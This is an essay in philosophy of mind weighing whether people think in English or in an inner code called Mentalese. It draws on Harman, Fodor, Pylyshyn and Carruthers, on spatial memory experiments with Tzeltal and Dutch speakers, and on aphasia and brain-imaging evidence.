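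Katz and Fodor also claimed that readings explain facts about language that are hard to explain otherwise. English speakers notice that "The paint is silent" is odd in a way that "The paint is wet" is not. Katz and Fodor attributed this to readings that do not fit together. Harman attributed it to general knowledge, since paints don't make noise. If some did, nobody would find the sentence strange. He cites the linguist James McCawley, who observed that people can report dreaming that a toothbrush was pregnant, and that someone who says his toothbrush is trying to kill him needs a psychiatric clinic rather than a remedial English course. These examples remove one reason for believing in readings, but they don't show that hearers understand speech without them.

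### What understanding Mentalese would require

Suppose Ruth understands "The door is shut" by translating it into Mentalese. The translation can help her only if she understands Mentalese. The philosopher David Lewis made the same objection to theories like Katz's. A person could translate an English sentence into a special notation without knowing what the sentence means, and a translation into Latin might do just as well.

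This leads to a dilemma much like the one Cole raised about sameness of meaning. If Ruth has to translate Mentalese into a third language to understand it, the translations never end. If she can understand Mentalese without translating it, she may be able to understand English that way too, which would make Mentalese unnecessary. The philosopher Simon Blackburn wrote in 1984 that familiar arguments of this kind "destroy" any theory that words get their meaning by being reinterpreted in another medium.

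Laurence and Margolis distinguish three versions of the objection, about how people learn a language, how they understand it and how it comes to have meaning. Fodor answered the version about learning by saying that nobody learns Mentalese, because it is innate. He answered the version about understanding by saying that people understand Mentalese in a different sense from the one in which they understand English. His explanation for why people couldn't understand English the way they understand Mentalese was that English is learned and Mentalese is not. Laurence and Margolis point out that this answers the question about learning again and leaves the question about understanding unanswered.

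Block (1986) draws the distinction Fodor needs. Words on a page have what Block calls "inherited" meaning, because they must be translated into the language of thought to be understood, while at least some representations in the brain need no translation and so have "autonomous" meaning. This distinction shows where the series of translations could stop, but not why English sentences in the head could not have autonomous meaning too.

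Computers show that such a series of translations can stop, since a machine's circuits carry out the instructions from a compiler without translating them again. Similarly, Ruth's understanding of a Mentalese sentence might consist in what the sentence does in her, such as leading her to reach for the handle before she walks into the door. However, a system can manipulate symbols correctly even if they aren't about anything in particular. Pylyshyn imagines a computer program that can hold a sensible conversation but has no senses. If someone replaced the words in its vocabulary and changed nothing else, it might converse equally well about an entirely different subject. He concludes that symbols must be connected to perception before they can refer to the world. Harman similarly says that when people think in English, its words get their meaning from their role in perception, inference and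 action. Both accounts end the regress in the same way, and neither gives a reason to prefer Mentalese to English.

Laurence and Margolis themselves reply that the objection rests on the mistaken assumption that the only reason to believe in a language of thought is to explain how people learn, understand and mean things by natural language. Its defenders have other reasons. How a person reacts to a situation depends on how she represents it, she can reason about situations that don't exist, and many mental processes seem to rearrange the parts of representations. If these are good reasons, it doesn't matter that one account of meaning might work for both Mentalese and natural language. A defender of Mentalese could hold, for instance, that its symbols and English words both get their meaning from how people use them.

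This is a good defence of the language of thought, but it gives the decoding view little support. Laurence and Margolis define the language of thought broadly enough that it need not be distinct from a natural language. Harman could accept all their reasons and add that the inner system of an adult English speaker includes English. To show that Ruth translates what Ben says, we would need evidence that she converts it into something else. The regress objection doesn't rule this out, but it does show that translation could never fully explain how she understands him.

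### One inner code for speech and sight

Pylyshyn argues for the conversion on the grounds that we can compare what we hear with what we see, as Ruth does when she looks at the door and sees that Ben is wrong. She cannot have a stored list that pairs descriptions with scenes, because there is no limit to the number of either she might encounter. She therefore needs a procedure that breaks both the sentence and the scene into parts and relates the parts to each other. Since she has to analyse both anyway, he argues, the simplest assumption is that both analyses produce expressions in a single inner code, which he calls Mentalese.

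He finds further support in how people reason and remember. They can combine information from any of the senses, and they easily forget how they learned something. The next day, Ruth may remember that the door was open without remembering whether she saw it or Ben told her. We would expect this if memory stored the information in a form specific to neither speech nor sight.

The mind might instead store what it sees as pictures. Pylyshyn replies that Ruth would still have to analyse a picture before she could say what it showed, so storing it would only postpone the conversion. He also notes that how similar two things look to people depends on what they think the things are, which suggests that people compare scenes they have already interpreted. He presents all this as speculation and doesn't rule out more than one inner code, but he knows of no convincing argument for a second.

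The argument from simplicity supports a common code, but not one distinct from English. If the mind had only speech and sight to connect, one direct converter between them would be enough, whereas a separate code would need two. With five senses and speech, connecting every pair directly would take 15 converters, while a separate code would take only six. But if English itself were the common code, five would be enough, one for each sense.

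Pylyshyn has a better reason to deny that the common code is English. The code would need terms for everything people can recognise by looking, including textures and shapes for which English has no single word. Infants and animals also perceive the world without knowing English. Perception is therefore unlikely to be analysed into English. Harman could accept this, since he believed that much mental representation is not in language. Ruth might understand Ben's sentence in English and convert it into another code only to check it against what she saw. Pylyshyn's argument makes it likely that hearers can convert sentences into a code they share with perception, but not that they must do so to understand them.

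### What hearers have to infer

A hearer usually has to work out more than the words convey, although both views make communication sound like the delivery of a thought from one head to another. In Pylyshyn's example, a child hears the word "dog" while an adult points at a spaniel. The adult might mean that animal, spaniels, mammals or living things in general. The child has to infer what the adult means from the situation and from what she understands about people.

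Adults also have to work out what a speaker means by a sentence. Suppose Ruth's grandmother, sitting in a draught, says "The door is open". She probably wants Ruth to close it. A friend who says the same words on the telephone, when Ruth is on her way over, probably means that Ruth can let herself in. Translating the sentence into Mentalese would not tell Ruth which of these the speaker meant, and neither would using the English sentence in her own thinking.

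The philosopher Paul Grice put such intentions at the centre of his 1957 account of meaning. In Harman's summary, what a speaker means is the thought he intends the hearer to attribute to him by recognising that intention. A speaker can do this without words. If Ruth's grandmother shivers because she is cold, Ruth may infer that she is cold, but her grandmother has not meant anything by it. If her grandmother catches Ruth's eye, shivers theatrically and looks at the door, she has meant that she is cold, and Ruth can understand her without any established code.

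The anthropologist Dan Sperber and the linguist Deirdre Wilson developed this approach in the 1980s. They accepted that hearers decode words, but argued that decoding provides only part of the evidence for what a speaker means. The hearer has to infer the rest by looking for an interpretation informative enough to be worth the effort of working it out. She has to infer even some of the literal content, as with Anna's "he" and "late".

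Some philosophers reject Grice's idea that meaning depends on intentions to communicate. Strawson (2018), in *Language without communication intention*, argues that a language could flourish in a community whose members had no such intentions. Harman notes that Grice's analysis fails for some uses of symbols in calculation, where a person may be writing only for herself. These objections apply to a theory of what meaning is, not to the more modest claim that Ruth has to work out what her grandmother wants.

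That claim affects both the decoding view and the incorporation view. Harman acknowledged that both need a further theory of what a message means in its setting, but he thought that in normal communication the hearer ends up with a thought in the speaker's words. If Sperber and Wilson are right, this happens less often than he supposed. Ruth may conclude that her grandmother wants the door closed, while her grandmother was thinking only that she was cold. They have understood each other well enough, even though their thoughts differ in both words and content.

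To reach her conclusion, Ruth also has to combine what she heard with what she sees and what she knows about her grandmother, so she needs some medium in which to combine them. This could be Pylyshyn's Mentalese, or English if she can put what she sees and remembers into words.

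## Whether English is precise enough to think in

To work out what her grandmother wants, Ruth has to reach a definite conclusion. If she thinks in English, it might be "She wants it closed". Those words could just as well be about a window or a bank account, but Ruth's thought is about the back door, and she gets up to shut it. Cases like this suggest that English is too imprecise to think in:

1. A medium of thought must be explicit: its sentences must settle, by themselves, which thoughts they carry.
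2. English sentences are not explicit.
3. So English is not the medium of thought.

In *Thought, Language and the Argument from Explicitness*, Vicente and Martínez-Manrique develop this argument in detail and accept it. They point out that an explicit language has to be more than compositional. If "bank" has two meanings, the rules for combining words can work perfectly and still give "Ben went to the bank" two meanings.

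### Why a thought might have to be explicit

Pinker defends the first premise by arguing that the mind works like a computing machine, which needs unambiguous symbols. This will not persuade anyone who doubts that minds work that way. Fodor argued more briefly in 2001 that a thought cannot leave its content open, because a thought just is its content. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique find this unhelpful, since what an English sentence expresses is also just its content.

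They offer a regress argument instead. When Ruth hears "The door is open", she has to combine the words with what she knows to work out which door her grandmother means. She must then hold the result in some medium. If the result also left open which door was meant, she would have to interpret it too, so at some point she must have a representation that needs no interpretation. They add that our own thoughts don't seem to need interpreting. For example, nobody thinks "he'll be late again" and then wonders who "he" is.

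The regress argument shows that thinkers don't have to interpret their thoughts, but not that the words in a thought settle its content by themselves. Ruth has to interpret her grandmother's words because she doesn't know what her grandmother had in mind. Anna's own "he" can be about Tom without a fuller sentence behind it, perhaps because of a simple link between the word and her memories of her brother, much as a bookmark picks out a page without describing it. The first premise is therefore plausible only if it means that everything in the thinker, taken together, must settle the content. A defender of thinking in English can accept this, but has to admit that a thought consists of more than its words.

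### An ambiguous word

*Do We Think in Words?* argues that we don't, using the sentence "Bob is dumb", which can mean that Bob is unintelligent or that he cannot speak. If having either thought were just having that sentence in mind, the paper argues, the two thoughts would be the same. They are different, so neither thought is the sentence.

This is a good argument against the view that a thought is a string of English words, and Harman agrees with its conclusion. He calls the simplest version of the incorporation view, on which thoughts correspond to English sentences as writing corresponds to speech, "trivially false", because thoughts are not ambiguous as sentences are. His "sentences under analysis" are meant to solve this problem by marking each word to show its sense, so Ruth would think either "Bob is dumb₁" or "Bob is dumb₂". The mark can be arbitrary, such as a number, and needs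 no definition. It matters because Ruth's other beliefs carry such marks too. From "Bob is dumb₁" she may infer that he will fail his exam, and from "Bob is dumb₂" that there is no point in telephoning him.

Grammar can be ambiguous as well. "They are visiting philosophers" can mean that they are philosophers on a visit or that they have gone to see some philosophers. Harman compares hearing the sentence one way or the other to seeing a line drawing of a staircase as viewed from the front or from the back. People can hear the sentence as having a particular structure without knowing any linguistics, just as they can see the staircase without knowing any geometry. Pylyshyn explains that this is how Harman avoids a vicious circle. If a thinker had to analyse the sentence she was thinking in, the analysis would be another thought, which would need analysing too.

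Carruthers gave a similar answer for conscious thoughts in a chapter of his 1996 book, *The involvement of language in conscious thinking*. He observed that a person who has listened to a lot of French without understanding it can run French sentences through her head and think nothing by them, so imagining the sound of a sentence is not enough for thought. But when someone imagines a sentence in a language she knows, it normally comes with its grammar and meaning, just as a sentence she hears already seems to mean something. Carruthers also suggested that thinking which never becomes conscious may use the structures of the thinker's language without imagined sounds. If so, the medium of thought could be a level of language beneath the sentences people hear in their heads, where the ambiguities of those sentences do not arise.

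A believer in Mentalese will ask what the meaning that comes with the sentence is. If it is a second representation, that representation seems to be the real thought and the English words seem to be its label. Carruthers could answer that the meaning consists in what the imagined sentence does. He similarly says that judging that grass is purple differs from imagining somebody saying "Grass is purple" in a squeaky voice, because a judgement has different causes and effects. But he admits he doesn't know what gives an imagined sentence one role rather than another.

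### Two sentences for one belief

English can also have several sentences for one thought. According to *Do We Think in Words?*, thinking that Bob loves Mary is the same as thinking that Mary is loved by Bob. But the sentences differ, so if we thought in English, accepting one would give us a different belief from accepting the other. The same work makes a parallel argument from the fact that people who speak only Spanish and people who speak only English can all believe that 1 + 1 = 2.

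These arguments confuse a belief's vehicle, the sentence in the head, with its content. A Spanish speaker and an English speaker may have beliefs with the same content while their heads contain different sentences. If "the same belief" means the same vehicle, we would need independent evidence that the two speakers share a vehicle, and the fact that both are right about the sum is no evidence of that. Mentalese might also contain pairs such as "it is cold and it is wet" and "it is wet and it is cold", but few people would conclude from this that nobody can think in Mentalese.

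Harman assumes that an analysed sentence shows which person stands in which role, whatever the word order. Bob is the one who loves in both "Bob loves Mary" and "Mary is loved by Bob", so the analyses of the two sentences might be almost identical. Harman also holds that understanding a sentence involves being able to paraphrase it. Someone who moves easily between the active and the passive, and acts the same way on either, has no practical use for a distinction between the two beliefs.

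But the two sentences may not be perfectly equivalent in thought. Pylyshyn compares "that's a red ball" with "the color of that ball is red". He thinks grammar gives speakers several ways to assert essentially the same content, and that their choice probably depends partly on how they conceive of the situation. Someone worrying about Mary may naturally think of her as loved by Bob, while someone worrying about Bob may think of him as loving Mary. So synonymy shows that content does not depend on exact wording, but it gives us little reason to deny that people think in words.

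### A sentence that depends on its context

Context causes more trouble for English than ambiguity or synonymy. "It is raining" usually means that it is raining where the speaker is, and "All the students have gone on strike" usually concerns the students at one university. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique call a language explicit in the strong sense if every sentence settles its own content, and in the weak sense if every definite thought has at least one sentence that settles its content. English obviously fails the strong standard, but it could still meet the weak one, since a speaker can add "here" or "in this department". People might think in the longer sentences and shorten them to save time when they talk. Fodor's examples of inexplicit English could all be repaired this way, so they did not show that people cannot think in English.

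"John's car is empty" is hard to make precise. The car might be the one John owns, the one he is driving or the one he likes best. "The car owned by John is empty" settles that, but the car could be empty of people or of petrol. "The car owned by John has nobody inside" settles that too, but leaves unclear what counts as being inside, for example whether a mechanic with his head under the dashboard does. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique claim only that a fully precise sentence would probably be too long to manage, not that the process would never end. Carruthers allowed that a person could think "I want this chair to go there" and complete the thought by imagining the place, but no mental picture obviously completes the thought about John's car.

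Words that seem precise can be just as loose. The philosopher Charles Travis points out that "those leaves are green" may be true, in some contexts, of dead leaves painted green. Names have the same problem. The linguists Peter Culicover and Ray Jackendoff observe that "Ringo is the Beatle that I like the most" could be about the drummer or his waxwork at Madame Tussauds. Changing "Ringo" to "the statue of Ringo" still leaves open whether the speaker means the statue or a photograph of it.

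Some philosophers of language, known as minimalists, deny that such sentences are incomplete. Herman Cappelen and Ernest Lepore hold that "John is ready" expresses a complete thought, which is true if and only if John is ready. Emma Borg holds that it expresses the thought that John is ready for something. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique accept that a stranger who overheard the sentence might have a thought that general. But John's wife picks up the car keys because she thinks he is ready to leave, and the thought that he is ready for something would not explain why she does. This seems right, and it means that minimalism cannot save the view that the words in her head are her whole thought.

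Thoughts may not always be as definite as the argument requires. Suppose Ruth glances across the car park, thinks "John's car is empty", and then discovers a dog asleep on the back seat. She may not have considered dogs at all, and may have to decide now whether the car counts as empty. If so, her thought was no more precise than the English sentence. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique set vagueness aside, but some of the looseness in "empty" and "green" could be vagueness that thoughts share. The cases that count against English are those in which the thinker plainly has one thing in mind but her words leave it open, like the wife's thought that John is ready to leave.

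Harman's numbered senses may not be enough for these cases. "Dumb" has a few established meanings that a speaker can learn and keep apart, but "John's car" can mean the car he crashed, the car he has bet on in a race, or a car related to him in almost any other way. A thinker who marked each relation separately would need far more marks than English has word senses, and would often have to invent one on the spot. Someone who holds that we think in English would do better to say that Ruth's words are connected to the rest of what she knows about John and the car, as Anna's "he" is connected to Tom.

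By 2006, Carruthers had come to believe that we ultimately think in a medium other than natural language. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique believe that something like the argument from explicitness changed his mind. They hold that we think in Mentalese and use the words in our heads only as an aid. *Do We Think in Words?* likewise compares words in the head to the icons on a computer screen, which let people control electrical activity that looks nothing like the icons. But it rejects an innate code, partly because images don't divide into separate parts as sentences do. The argument from explicitness can't settle this disagreement, because even if English is too imprecise to think in, the real medium might not consist of sentences.

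### Whether an analysed sentence is still English

Harman answers the problem of ambiguity, in his weaker version of the incorporation view, by proposing that we think in the logical forms of sentences rather than in the sentences as we speak them. A logical form, as linguists use the term, is a structure that shows who does what to whom and how much of the sentence is affected by words like "not" and "every". "All the guests didn't come", for instance, has one logical form on which nobody came and another on which some people did. Harman supposes that these structures contain most of the relevant words, with numbers to distinguish their senses.

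Pinker and Pylyshyn could describe Mentalese in much the same way, as free of ambiguity and showing who does what to whom. A structure in Ruth's head might combine a symbol for Bob with a symbol for being unable to speak. Harman can call the second symbol the word "dumb₂", and Pylyshyn can call it a concept, but so far they differ only about what to call it. By the standard of identity, the structure is not an English sentence, since its words may not be in English order. Whether it matches English in structure depends on which grammar we compare it with, the one a listener hears or the deeper one linguists propose.

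Harman and a defender of Mentalese would disagree about facts if they gave different answers about where the structures came from. On Harman's account, Ruth acquires these structures by learning English, and someone who learns Russian acquires different ones. On the most straightforward version of the Mentalese view, both speakers have the same kind of structures, and had them before they learned to talk. Evidence that speakers of different languages build different structures for the same message would support Harman. If the structures turned out to be the same, that would suggest the analysis had removed everything distinctively English.

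William of Ockham's work on mental language raises the same problem for Latin. The philosopher Peter Geach accused Ockham of copying Latin grammar into the mind, and John Trentman defended him. The charge is serious because a mental grammar copied from Latin would fit Latin whether or not anybody thought in it. To answer the charge, we need a reason for attributing some features of Latin to thought but not others.

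One way to test whether thought needs a feature of language is to ask whether changing that feature could make a true sentence false. In Latin, "puella puerum amat" means that the girl loves the boy. Exchanging the case endings gives "puellam puer amat", which means that the boy loves the girl. Thought must therefore have some way to distinguish who loves from who is loved, though not necessarily by endings, since English uses word order. It must also distinguish one boy from several. But the Latin word for a table is feminine, and if it had been masculine, the same sentences about tables would have been true. A thinker doesn't need that kind of gender, or the "it" in "it rained", which doesn't refer to anything, or the "s" on "loves" in "Bob loves Mary".

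If we removed every such feature from both English and Latin, the two might turn out to be the same system, and there would be little reason to call it English. But some differences might survive. English speakers have to choose between "a dog barked" and "the dog barked", while Latin has no articles and "canis latravit" covers both. Either a Roman who heard his own dog had a thought more definite than his sentence, as the argument from explicitness predicts, or the rest of what he knew made it a thought about that dog. The test shows which distinctions a thinker needs to be able to make, but not whether she makes them with words.

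### Whether Mentalese is an unnecessary extra

Hauser argues that we don't need Mentalese because public languages can serve the same purpose. He considers this the more economical view and public languages the sensible place to look first. He also observes that the creatures that clearly have an unlimited capacity for new thoughts are the ones that openly use languages with rules that can apply to their own results. If people didn't need language for such thoughts, we might expect to find other animals with the capacity but not the language.

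Speakers are much cleverer than other creatures, which is some evidence that language is connected to the more powerful kinds of thinking, but it doesn't show that language is the medium of that thinking. Humans could have developed a richer Mentalese first, which then enabled them to learn languages. Another possibility, which is Pinker's explanation, is that learning a language might give people access to what others know, and so more to think about, without changing the medium they think in.

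The argument from economy, which appeals to Ockham's razor, works only if English is sufficient for thought, and Vicente and Martínez-Manrique deny that it is. If Hauser replied that people think in English sentences with numbered senses, a logical form and connections to everything else they know, he would be adding a lot to the English we can observe. His theory could still be simpler than one that includes both English and Mentalese, but we could no longer tell by counting languages.

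### Thinking without English

Infants and animals appear to think without English, which makes it harder to claim that thinking in English is the more economical hypothesis. *Do We Think in Words?* argues, much as Fodor did, that a child could not learn a language unless she could already think. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique report that the view that people think in their own languages has become unpopular partly because psychology has succeeded in explaining the behaviour of infants and animals. If infants have a wordless medium of thought, they have it before they learn English, and it would be economical to suppose that they keep using it afterwards.

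Harman notes that some philosophers and psychologists deny that creatures without language have beliefs in the full sense. On their view, when a dog waits at the door at six o'clock, we may interpret its behaviour as expressing a belief that its owner is coming home, but the dog needs no inner representation with that content. This view is less convincing for a child who is learning to talk. She has to tell words apart and remember what each one goes with before she has any language to do it in, and it would be strange to say that none of this was thinking.

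The objection therefore makes it very unlikely that all thought is verbal, but it does not count against Harman's weaker claim that some thought is verbal. That claim would be true if an adult had even one thought in English.

That children think without words before they learn a language doesn't show how much adults do so. A child may count on her fingers before she learns written numbers, but it doesn't follow that she later does long division on her fingers. *Do We Think in Words?* opens with the thought that authoritarian governments tend to be less responsive to the needs of their people than democratic ones. It concludes that a person could grasp even this without language, though it admits that most of us are inclined to think otherwise. Infants and animals provide no evidence either way, because they give no sign of having such thoughts. To find out whether adults use words for such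 thoughts, we have to study adults, for example by testing what they can still do after losing their language or while a verbal task occupies it.

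## What studies of people show about words and thinking

### What a memory has to contain

A person can describe a scene the next day only if they remembered the details the description needs. Levinson (1996) argues from this in *Frames of Reference and Molyneux's Question* that people have to remember where things are in terms their language can express.

Suppose a bottle stands on the ground near a chair. An English speaker can say that the bottle is in front of the chair, to the right of it or north of it. "In front of the chair" relies on the chair's own parts and stays true wherever the speaker stands. "To the right of the chair" relies on her viewpoint and becomes false if she walks round to the other side. "North of the chair" relies on fixed directions, so it stays true even if she moves or somebody turns the chair. Levinson calls these systems the intrinsic, relative and absolute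 frames of reference.

Speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language, routinely use the absolute frame for small things on a table, which English speakers rarely do. Levinson studied the dialect of Tenejapa, a mountainous part of Mexico where the land slopes down roughly towards the north. The word for "downhill" there also means north, and the word for "uphill" also means south, even on flat ground. A single word, "across", covers both east and west. Someone who wants one of two cups on a table may ask for the uphill one. According to Levinson, Tzeltal has no way to say "pass the cup to the left" or "the boy is in front of the tree", although *Time and Space in Tzeltal* reports that speakers sometimes use "front" and "back" from their own viewpoint.

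If a Tzeltal speaker remembers only that the bottle was to the right of the chair, he can't tell his wife the next day where it was. He would need to say "uphill", "downhill" or "across", and something to the right of a chair can lie in any compass direction. Levinson infers that, to answer her, he must have remembered the bottle's absolute position from the start. Since he can't predict which scenes he will want to describe, he would have to do the same for all of them.

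But the conversion fails only if he has forgotten which way he was facing. If he remembers that the bottle was on the right and that he was looking west, he can work out that it was to the north. Levinson accepts that such extra information would make conversion possible, and he reports that Tenejapans keep track of directions even when they can't see their surroundings. So of the three strengths of match, the argument supports only translatability. It shows that memory must keep enough information for a later description, but not what form that information takes.

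### The rotation experiments

To find out which frame people use when they aren't talking, Levinson's group devised experiments in which participants turn round. A participant sees three toy animals in a row on a table, all heading to his right, which is north. The experimenter removes the animals, waits 45 seconds, turns him to face a second table in the opposite direction, and asks him to rebuild the row exactly as it was. He can preserve the animals' relative direction by making them head to his right again, which is now south, or their absolute direction by making them head north, which is now to his left, and the instructions favour neither choice.

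Dutch speakers describe space much as English speakers do. Of 37 Dutch participants, 95% preserved the relative direction on at least four trials out of five. Of 27 Tenejapans, 75% preserved the absolute direction that often, and only two consistently preserved the relative one.

The two groups also differed when they had to draw a conclusion. A participant saw a yellow cube to the right of a blue cone, then turned round to a second table and saw a red cylinder to the right of the cube. She then went back to the first table and had to place the cylinder in relation to the cone. In relative terms, it belongs on the cone's right. But if her right was north at the first table, it was south at the second. In absolute terms, the cube is then north of the cone and the cylinder is south of the cube, far enough to be south of the cone too, so it belongs on the cone's left. The Dutch consistently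 chose the relative solution. Of the Tenejapans who answered consistently on at least seven of ten trials, 90% chose the absolute one.

The participants may have silently said "uphill" to themselves and remembered the word. If so, the experiment would tell us little about memory without words. In *Returning the tables*, a later defence of this research, Levinson, Kita and colleagues (2002) point out that experimenters can suppress silent rehearsal by giving participants a verbal task during the delay.

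One result suggests that language had some effect. When Tenejapans had to recognise the orientation of a card with two coloured circles on it, they were less consistent along the east–west axis, where their language has only one word for both directions, than along the north–south axis. However, the slope of the land may itself make north and south easier to keep track of.

Even if language causes the difference between the groups, it need not be the medium in which people remember. A Tenejapan might store a mental picture of the row, oriented to the hillside, with no words or grammar in it. Levinson himself treats imagery, gesture and language as separate systems that can all use the same frame. Gleitman and Papafragou (2013), in *Relations between language and thought*, describe the strongest form of Whorf's view as the claim that language becomes thought, or comes to have the same structure.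 The rotation experiments can't confirm this claim because they test only whether memory and speech draw the same distinction, which two media with entirely different structures could do.

### Whether language or the surroundings made the difference

The Dutch did the animal task in a laboratory, while the Tenejapans did it outdoors on their hill, near a large house. In *Turning the tables*, Li and Gleitman (2002) suspected that the surroundings might explain the results. They kept the language constant and changed the situation, following the example of Terry Au, who had re-examined Alfred Bloom's claim about Chinese. Bloom had reported that Chinese speakers were less likely than English speakers to interpret certain stories as being about what would have happened, and he connected this with the lack of a Chinese equivalent to the English subjunctive. Au changed the stories and found some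 that Chinese speakers interpreted this way more often than English speakers did.

Their participants were English-speaking students at the University of Pennsylvania. Eight of them described photographs of a toy girl and an umbrella to one another, using the relative frame in 82% of their descriptions and never using the absolute one. Other students did the animal task. Ten did it indoors with the blinds down, and most preserved the relative direction, as the Dutch had. Ten more did it in the same room with the blinds up and a view of the library, and 20 did it on a lawn surrounded by buildings. About half of each of these two groups preserved the absolute direction. The difference from the blinds-down group was statistically significant for the students on the lawn (p = 0.035) and just missed the usual threshold of 0.05 for those with the view (p = 0.056).

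The students who could see landmarks were also more likely to notice that the task was ambiguous. About 70% of them asked for clarification, compared with 20% of those who had the blinds down. So the task seems to measure, in part, how people interpret the instruction to make the row "the same". A participant who sees both solutions and chooses one can evidently represent the animals in both ways.

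Li and Gleitman then placed a pair of toy ducks at one end of each table. For 20 students, the ducks were on the student's right at both tables, and these students tended to preserve the relative direction. For another 20, the ducks were at the south end of both tables, and these students tended to preserve the absolute direction.

Levinson and colleagues replied that this doesn't show that English speakers used the absolute frame. A student could remember that the animals were heading towards the ducks, a description in the intrinsic frame that is easy to express in English. If she rebuilds the row that way, she will appear to use the relative frame when the ducks are on her right and the absolute frame when they are at the south end. The library may have had the same effect. To separate the frames, an experimenter has to turn or move the landmark and see whether participants keep the animals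 in line with it or with the compass. Levinson and colleagues ran variants of the experiments to do this and concluded that Li and Gleitman's results were consistent with their own hypothesis.

Their reply about the ducks seems right, since a single strategy explains both results. They also pointed out that they had predicted only that people generally won't use a frame in memory if their language lacks it. English has all three frames, so English speakers who switch between them are not evidence against this prediction. Tzeltal speakers who easily used the relative frame would be, and Li, Abarbanell and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial reasoning in Tenejapan Mayans*, found that they could use it when a task required it. Bohnemeyer and Levinson replied that the two sides were partly asking different questions. Levinson's side wanted to know how people code space in their own surroundings when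 they respond without reflecting.

This response is consistent with the claim about habit, but it undermines the argument about what memory must contain. If Tzeltal speakers can easily remember what was on their left when they need to, their memory isn't limited to what their language can express. Language may still influence which frame of reference they use by default.

Other evidence also suggests that language influences spatial thinking. Speakers of one Tamil dialect describe space in absolute terms and speakers of another in relative terms, and the two groups tend to solve rotation tasks in ways that match their dialects. In an Australian Aboriginal community that talks about space in absolute terms, a researcher filmed two tellings of the same story, two years apart. The gestures preserved every compass direction, including that of a boat rolling over to the west. Levinson and colleagues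 found no general correlation between this pattern and literacy or schooling across their samples. But they did find one among the Tamil speakers, so the comparison between the dialects doesn't isolate the effect of language.

People also sometimes remember arrangements of objects differently from how they describe them. In nine communities, people remember small arrangements by the surroundings more often than by their own left and right. Yet some of these communities describe the arrangements mainly by the objects' own parts, such as front and back, and the others use all three kinds of description. Together, the studies make it likely that language is one influence on spatial habits, along with the landscape and the setting of the task.

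Such an influence could be left over from learning to talk. Carruthers, in *The cognitive functions of language*, discusses Yucatec, another Mayan language, in which many nouns work like "mud" in English. Its speakers tend to see objects as similar if they are made of the same material, whereas English speakers go more by shape. Carruthers accepts the finding but points out that a language can teach children what to notice without being what they later think in. Similarly, someone who has heard "uphill" and "downhill" since infancy may have learned to keep track of the slope, and may now do so without words.

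### Reasoning after losing language

Aphasia, a loss of language through brain damage, lets researchers study what words contribute to thinking after childhood. Carruthers reports that many people with severe aphasia remain good at visual and spatial tasks, and that many manage well in daily life. He describes a man, studied by Rosemary Varley, who can neither produce nor understand sentences. The man has particular trouble with verbs, has lost words such as "belief" and "wants", and has little language left except nouns. Yet he drives, looks after the family finances, and communicates well with single words and pantomime.

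He also passed tests of causal reasoning and of understanding other people's minds, which the researchers explained to him using nouns and pantomime. In a typical test of understanding other minds, a woman puts an object in a basket and leaves the room, and somebody else moves it to a box. The participant has to predict where she will look when she returns. To say "basket" or point to it, he has to recognise that she falsely believes the object is still there.

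Varley's patient had matching difficulties in speaking and understanding, which Carruthers takes to suggest that the damage had affected his underlying knowledge of language. If he had lost only his speech, we could conclude very little. People who cannot control their mouths, or cannot turn a complete inner sentence into sounds, may still have the sentence. They might understand what others say perfectly well, which would show that they had kept their grammar.

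It is simpler to suppose that the man lost grammatical structures along with the ability to use English with others. Someone who believes we think in language could still suppose that the structures survive in his brain, cut off from both speech and hearing. Harman's analysed sentences, for example, have no sounds, so a person might keep them after losing the ability to use English with others. But anyone who takes this view would have to explain why the injury blocked the routes in both directions and left the structures unharmed.

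If he did, his thought that the woman will look in the basket can't be an English sentence, so the case is good evidence against identity for thoughts of this kind. The case is less clear evidence about structural match. "She thinks it is in the basket" contains one sentence inside another, and the man's thought may have a similar structure. His medium of thought would then resemble language even though he can no longer use language, which would fit Fodor's view. But he may instead imagine the room as she last saw it and picture what she will do, without any sentence-like structure.

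The man also spent decades speaking normally before his injury, and Carruthers suggests that language had by then finished "loading the mind with information". By contrast, profoundly deaf children of hearing parents have cognitive limitations in some areas if they have not yet learned to sign. But nobody has been able to tell them most of what other children hear every day, so we can't infer from these limitations that they lack a medium of thought.

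In general, an ability that survives aphasia is more informative than one that disappears. If a patient can still do arithmetic, then arithmetic doesn't depend on whatever part of her language she has lost. But losing arithmetic doesn't show that it depends on language, because the injury may have damaged a separate system for numbers near the language areas.

### What brain imaging adds

Studies of healthy people avoid the problem that an injury may have damaged several systems at once. A scanner that tracks blood flow can show which parts of the brain become more active when a person reads a sentence and which do when she solves a problem. Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, refers to imaging research that finds the brain's language system to be distinct from its systems for other kinds of thinking, although they interact. He also describes work by Evelina Fedorenko, Roger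 Levy and their laboratories that distinguishes two kinds of linguistic competence. Formal competence is implicit knowledge of the rules for producing and interpreting sentences. Functional competence combines language with other abilities, such as causal reasoning and an understanding of people. Formal competence is enough to notice that "the street are wet" is ungrammatical, but not to infer that it rained.

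GPT-2, a small language model by current standards, can predict how language areas of the brain respond to sentences and how much longer people take to read a sentence with a surprising twist. Yet models of this kind do far worse on tasks that require functional competence. This suggests that a system can process sentences well without being able to reason well about what they describe. This finding is only indirect evidence about people, since a model may predict the brain's responses without working as the brain does.

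If a person's language areas are inactive while she solves a puzzle, she is probably not composing English sentences to solve it. Activity in those areas is harder to interpret, because she may be reasoning in English or silently commenting on a solution she reaches in another way. Even the clearest result would count mainly against the view that we think in the language we speak. A scanner shows only where activity occurs, and a part of the brain outside the language system could still use representations structured like sentences.

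Tenenbaum holds that thinking begins before language, in infants and other animals, but he also calls language "a medium of thought" for long-term planning and problem solving. He and his colleagues have built computer models in which a language model translates English into an inner programming language that represents probabilities, and a separate process reasons with the result. These models implement the decoding view. They answer the objection that nobody can say how the translation might work, but they are not evidence that people's minds work the same way.

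### How often people talk to themselves

To find out how much inner speech varies from person to person, Hurlburt gave people headphones that bleeped at random intervals during their day. At each bleep, participants immediately noted what was passing through their minds, and Hurlburt later interviewed them for more detail. According to Carruthers, every participant without schizophrenia reported some inner speech. The rate ranged from 7% to 80% of the moments sampled, with most people above half. Most also reported visual images and feelings, each in up to half of the sampled moments.

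The samples were small, and people may not report their experience accurately. Someone who assumes that thinking means talking to oneself might falsely remember thinking in words. Recording the experience right away reduces this risk but can't remove it. As Carruthers says, researchers should be able to test for this, for example by checking whether people who hold this assumption report more inner speech than people who don't.

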